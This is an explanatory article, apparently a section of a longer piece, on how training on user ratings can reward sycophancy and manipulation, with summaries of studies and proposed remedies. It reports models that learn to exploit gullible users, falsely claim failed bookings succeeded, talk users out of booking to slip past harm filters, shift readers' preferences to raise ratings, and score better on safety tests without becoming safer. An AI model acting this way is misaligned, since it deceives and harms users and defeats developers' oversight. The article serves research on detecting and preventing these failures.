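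The model identified exploitable users from short background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also occurred when the descriptions didn't include gullibility. A real assistant might find similar clues in its memory of earlier chats. But a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

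Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users looked the same as before. Asking a model to reason before it replied didn't reliably expose the problem either. In its written reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

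Much of this setup is artificial. The users were language models told how to react, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In the advice setting, users who tried the harmful action always had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. They found similar results with larger models, but only up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of users if their feedback rewards the exploitation. It doesn't show how many real users give such feedback, or how often developers' other safeguards would prevent the problem.

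### What real users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude in December 2025, offers some evidence from real users. It counts an exchange as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, distorts their value judgements or leads them to act against their values. The researchers usually couldn't observe these effects, so they looked for exchanges that could cause them, such as Claude confirming a user's theory that her family is spying on her. The most severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic.

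To find out how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They compared the share of thumbs-up with the average for the whole sample:

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to disempower | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Signs that it had happened | Above average | Below average | Below average |

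In a typical case from the bottom right of the table, a user sends a former partner a message that Claude wrote and then regrets it. By contrast, people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Many had acted on those beliefs, for instance by ending a relationship.

The way the researchers identified these cases partly explains the pattern. They often recognized a harmful action by the user's regret, so low ratings are expected. They recognized false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user is more likely to make. The top row doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't prove harm, because a user who asks for a ready-made message and gets one may just be pleased with it.

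Even so, the top row matters for training, because a developer who rewarded thumbs-up without any correction would, on average, score these conversations as better than normal. Most of the users in them had asked for a verdict or a script, so a model could learn the pattern just by giving people what they asked for.

### Changing what people want

A model can also win approval by changing a person's preferences. Suppose a news assistant can send a reader either balanced or alarming stories. She would rate balanced news 7 out of 10 every month. She would rate alarming news 4 in the first month, then get used to it and rate it 9 every month after. If the model is trained to maximize her total rating over two months, balanced news scores higher, 14 to 13. Over three months, alarming news scores higher, 22 to 21, and over a year it leads 103 to 84. But by her original standards, a year of alarming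 news would score only 48.

The later ratings in this example are sincere, because by then the reader enjoys the alarming stories and nobody has to deceive her about their content. The developer can't decide from the ratings alone whether the reader's original preferences or her new ones should count. A change of taste isn't always bad, since someone may learn to enjoy opera in the same way. But training rewards the change because it raises ratings, whether or not the reader would have agreed to it.

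There is little direct evidence that current training does this to chatbot users. The closest case in Williams and colleagues' study is the advice setting, where the model persuaded uncertain users to try something and then benefited from their good experience, which the researchers had programmed in advance. They also trained over conversations of up to ten steps, but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour because training became unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve, and cite earlier work that found similar incentives in recommender systems. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation could change how people judged a conflict, but didn't test whether the change lasted.

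This possibility complicates the obvious remedy of giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI said it would do after the GPT-4o update. The change should help when people like a reply today and regret it next week. But in the news example, changing the reader's taste is worthwhile because later reactions count.

### Judging after the consequences are known

A more specific remedy is to ask for feedback after people have seen what a reply led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight feedback. In simplified form, an immediate rating and a hindsight rating estimate:

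V_now = Σ b(s | m) · U(s, a)

V_later = Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, a is what the user does, and U is the value of doing it in that state. The sum runs over all the states. In the first formula, b(s | m) is the probability the user assigns to state s after reading the assistant's message m. In the second, P(s) comes from a source that the message can't affect. The message can influence what the user does in both cases, but it can also influence how good the result looks only in the first.

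Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely tells her that a model has 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.8. When the television arrives, she finds that it lacks 8K and is worth −1 to her. Immediate ratings would therefore reward the false claim, while hindsight ratings would reward an assistant that admitted the shop had nothing suitable.

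Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. One language model played the shopper, worked out whether the purchase met her needs, and then chose between two conversations. The researchers trained assistants on 10,000 such choices, with or without this information. Then 200 people used one of the two assistants to shop from a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

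| Training | Immediate rating (of 5) | Rating in hindsight | Average value of decision | Buyers who returned the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them could not have told which assistant was misleading people. The hindsight-trained model also did better on a separate test of hallucination, though its sycophancy score improved only slightly.

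The experiment suited the method well, because each product either met the requirement or didn't, and the shopper found out at once. Hindsight helps only if the person giving the rating learns of the mistake from what happens afterward, and many consequences are slower and harder to interpret. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people less willing to apologize, and someone who never apologizes may never learn how well an apology would have gone. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs still approved of their conversations even after apparently acting on those beliefs.

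A simulation can include consequences that the user would never see, but it can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant at least has no incentive to distort the simulation, because its message doesn't affect the simulator's view of the facts. This protects the training signal from the assistant's claims, but not from the simulator's errors. Simulation also doesn't settle which of the user's preferences should count if the assistant has changed them.

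### Written principles alongside ratings

Developers can also write rules for how a model should behave and apply them even when users would prefer something else. In Naveed and Fain's study, such rules, in the form of accuracy-first instructions, made the model much more accurate under pressure, so a written rule can reduce sycophancy considerably. The instructions also lowered satisfaction, so a developer who then picked the version with the best ratings would undo the improvement.

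A written rule has no effect unless the developer trains or tests for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but none of the launch tests checked for it.

Williams and colleagues tried to enforce rules during training by having another language model read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data, even if the user had liked them. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best.

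In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Questioning whether someone really wants to travel breaks no obvious rule, so the filter often let it through. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of the data. This sometimes improved the model's scores on safety tests without making the model much safer, which could give a developer false confidence.

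A reward model can also learn from principles and ratings together. *Who's in Charge?* tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 requests designed to invite disempowering answers, and the reward model chose among them. Letting it choose from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. This is better than the thumbs-up data, which seemed to favour such exchanges, but the general principles still gave little protection against the problem. The requests were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the result is only a rough guide.

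### Using reactions only to find failures

A third approach is to keep users' reactions out of the reward and use them to decide which conversations to examine. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Language models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then check whether a mistake by the assistant may have caused the change, and group similar problems together. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI doesn't treat good sentiment as a goal or a training target.

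The assistant was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec's rules in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for code to delete some data from a spreadsheet. The assistant didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and wrote code that deleted entire rows. In another, the assistant ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, which was harmless on its own, but it did this eight times in a row until the user told it to stop.

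In this method, the user's reaction only has to point to a possible failure. A language model then reads the conversation and can conclude that the assistant did nothing wrong, for example when the user is upset about bad news. The search can also find a real problem by accident. In one case, a user had asked for help with a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in scams, and the search flagged the conversation because the message described distress. On a test with expert labels, GPT-5 did this work better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, finding more real problems without raising more false alarms.

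The "twice as likely" figure calls for some caution because Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. A user's complaint may also help a language model detect a violation that it would miss in a calm conversation, which would explain part of the difference.

A search that starts from unhappy users will also miss most failures if unhappy conversations are uncommon. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and the model breaks a rule in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. The search can then find at most 100 violations and misses the other 950. Sycophancy is especially likely to be missed because it pleases people.

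Developers can also make sentiment a target again without putting it in the reward. If they compare versions of a model by how many violations the search finds, a version that keeps users cheerful will look better even if it fails them just as often. In the example, halving the number of conversations in which the mood worsens could cut the violations found from 100 to about 50 without preventing any. Developers can detect this by having the same language models read a random sample of all conversations, including those in which the user was delighted.
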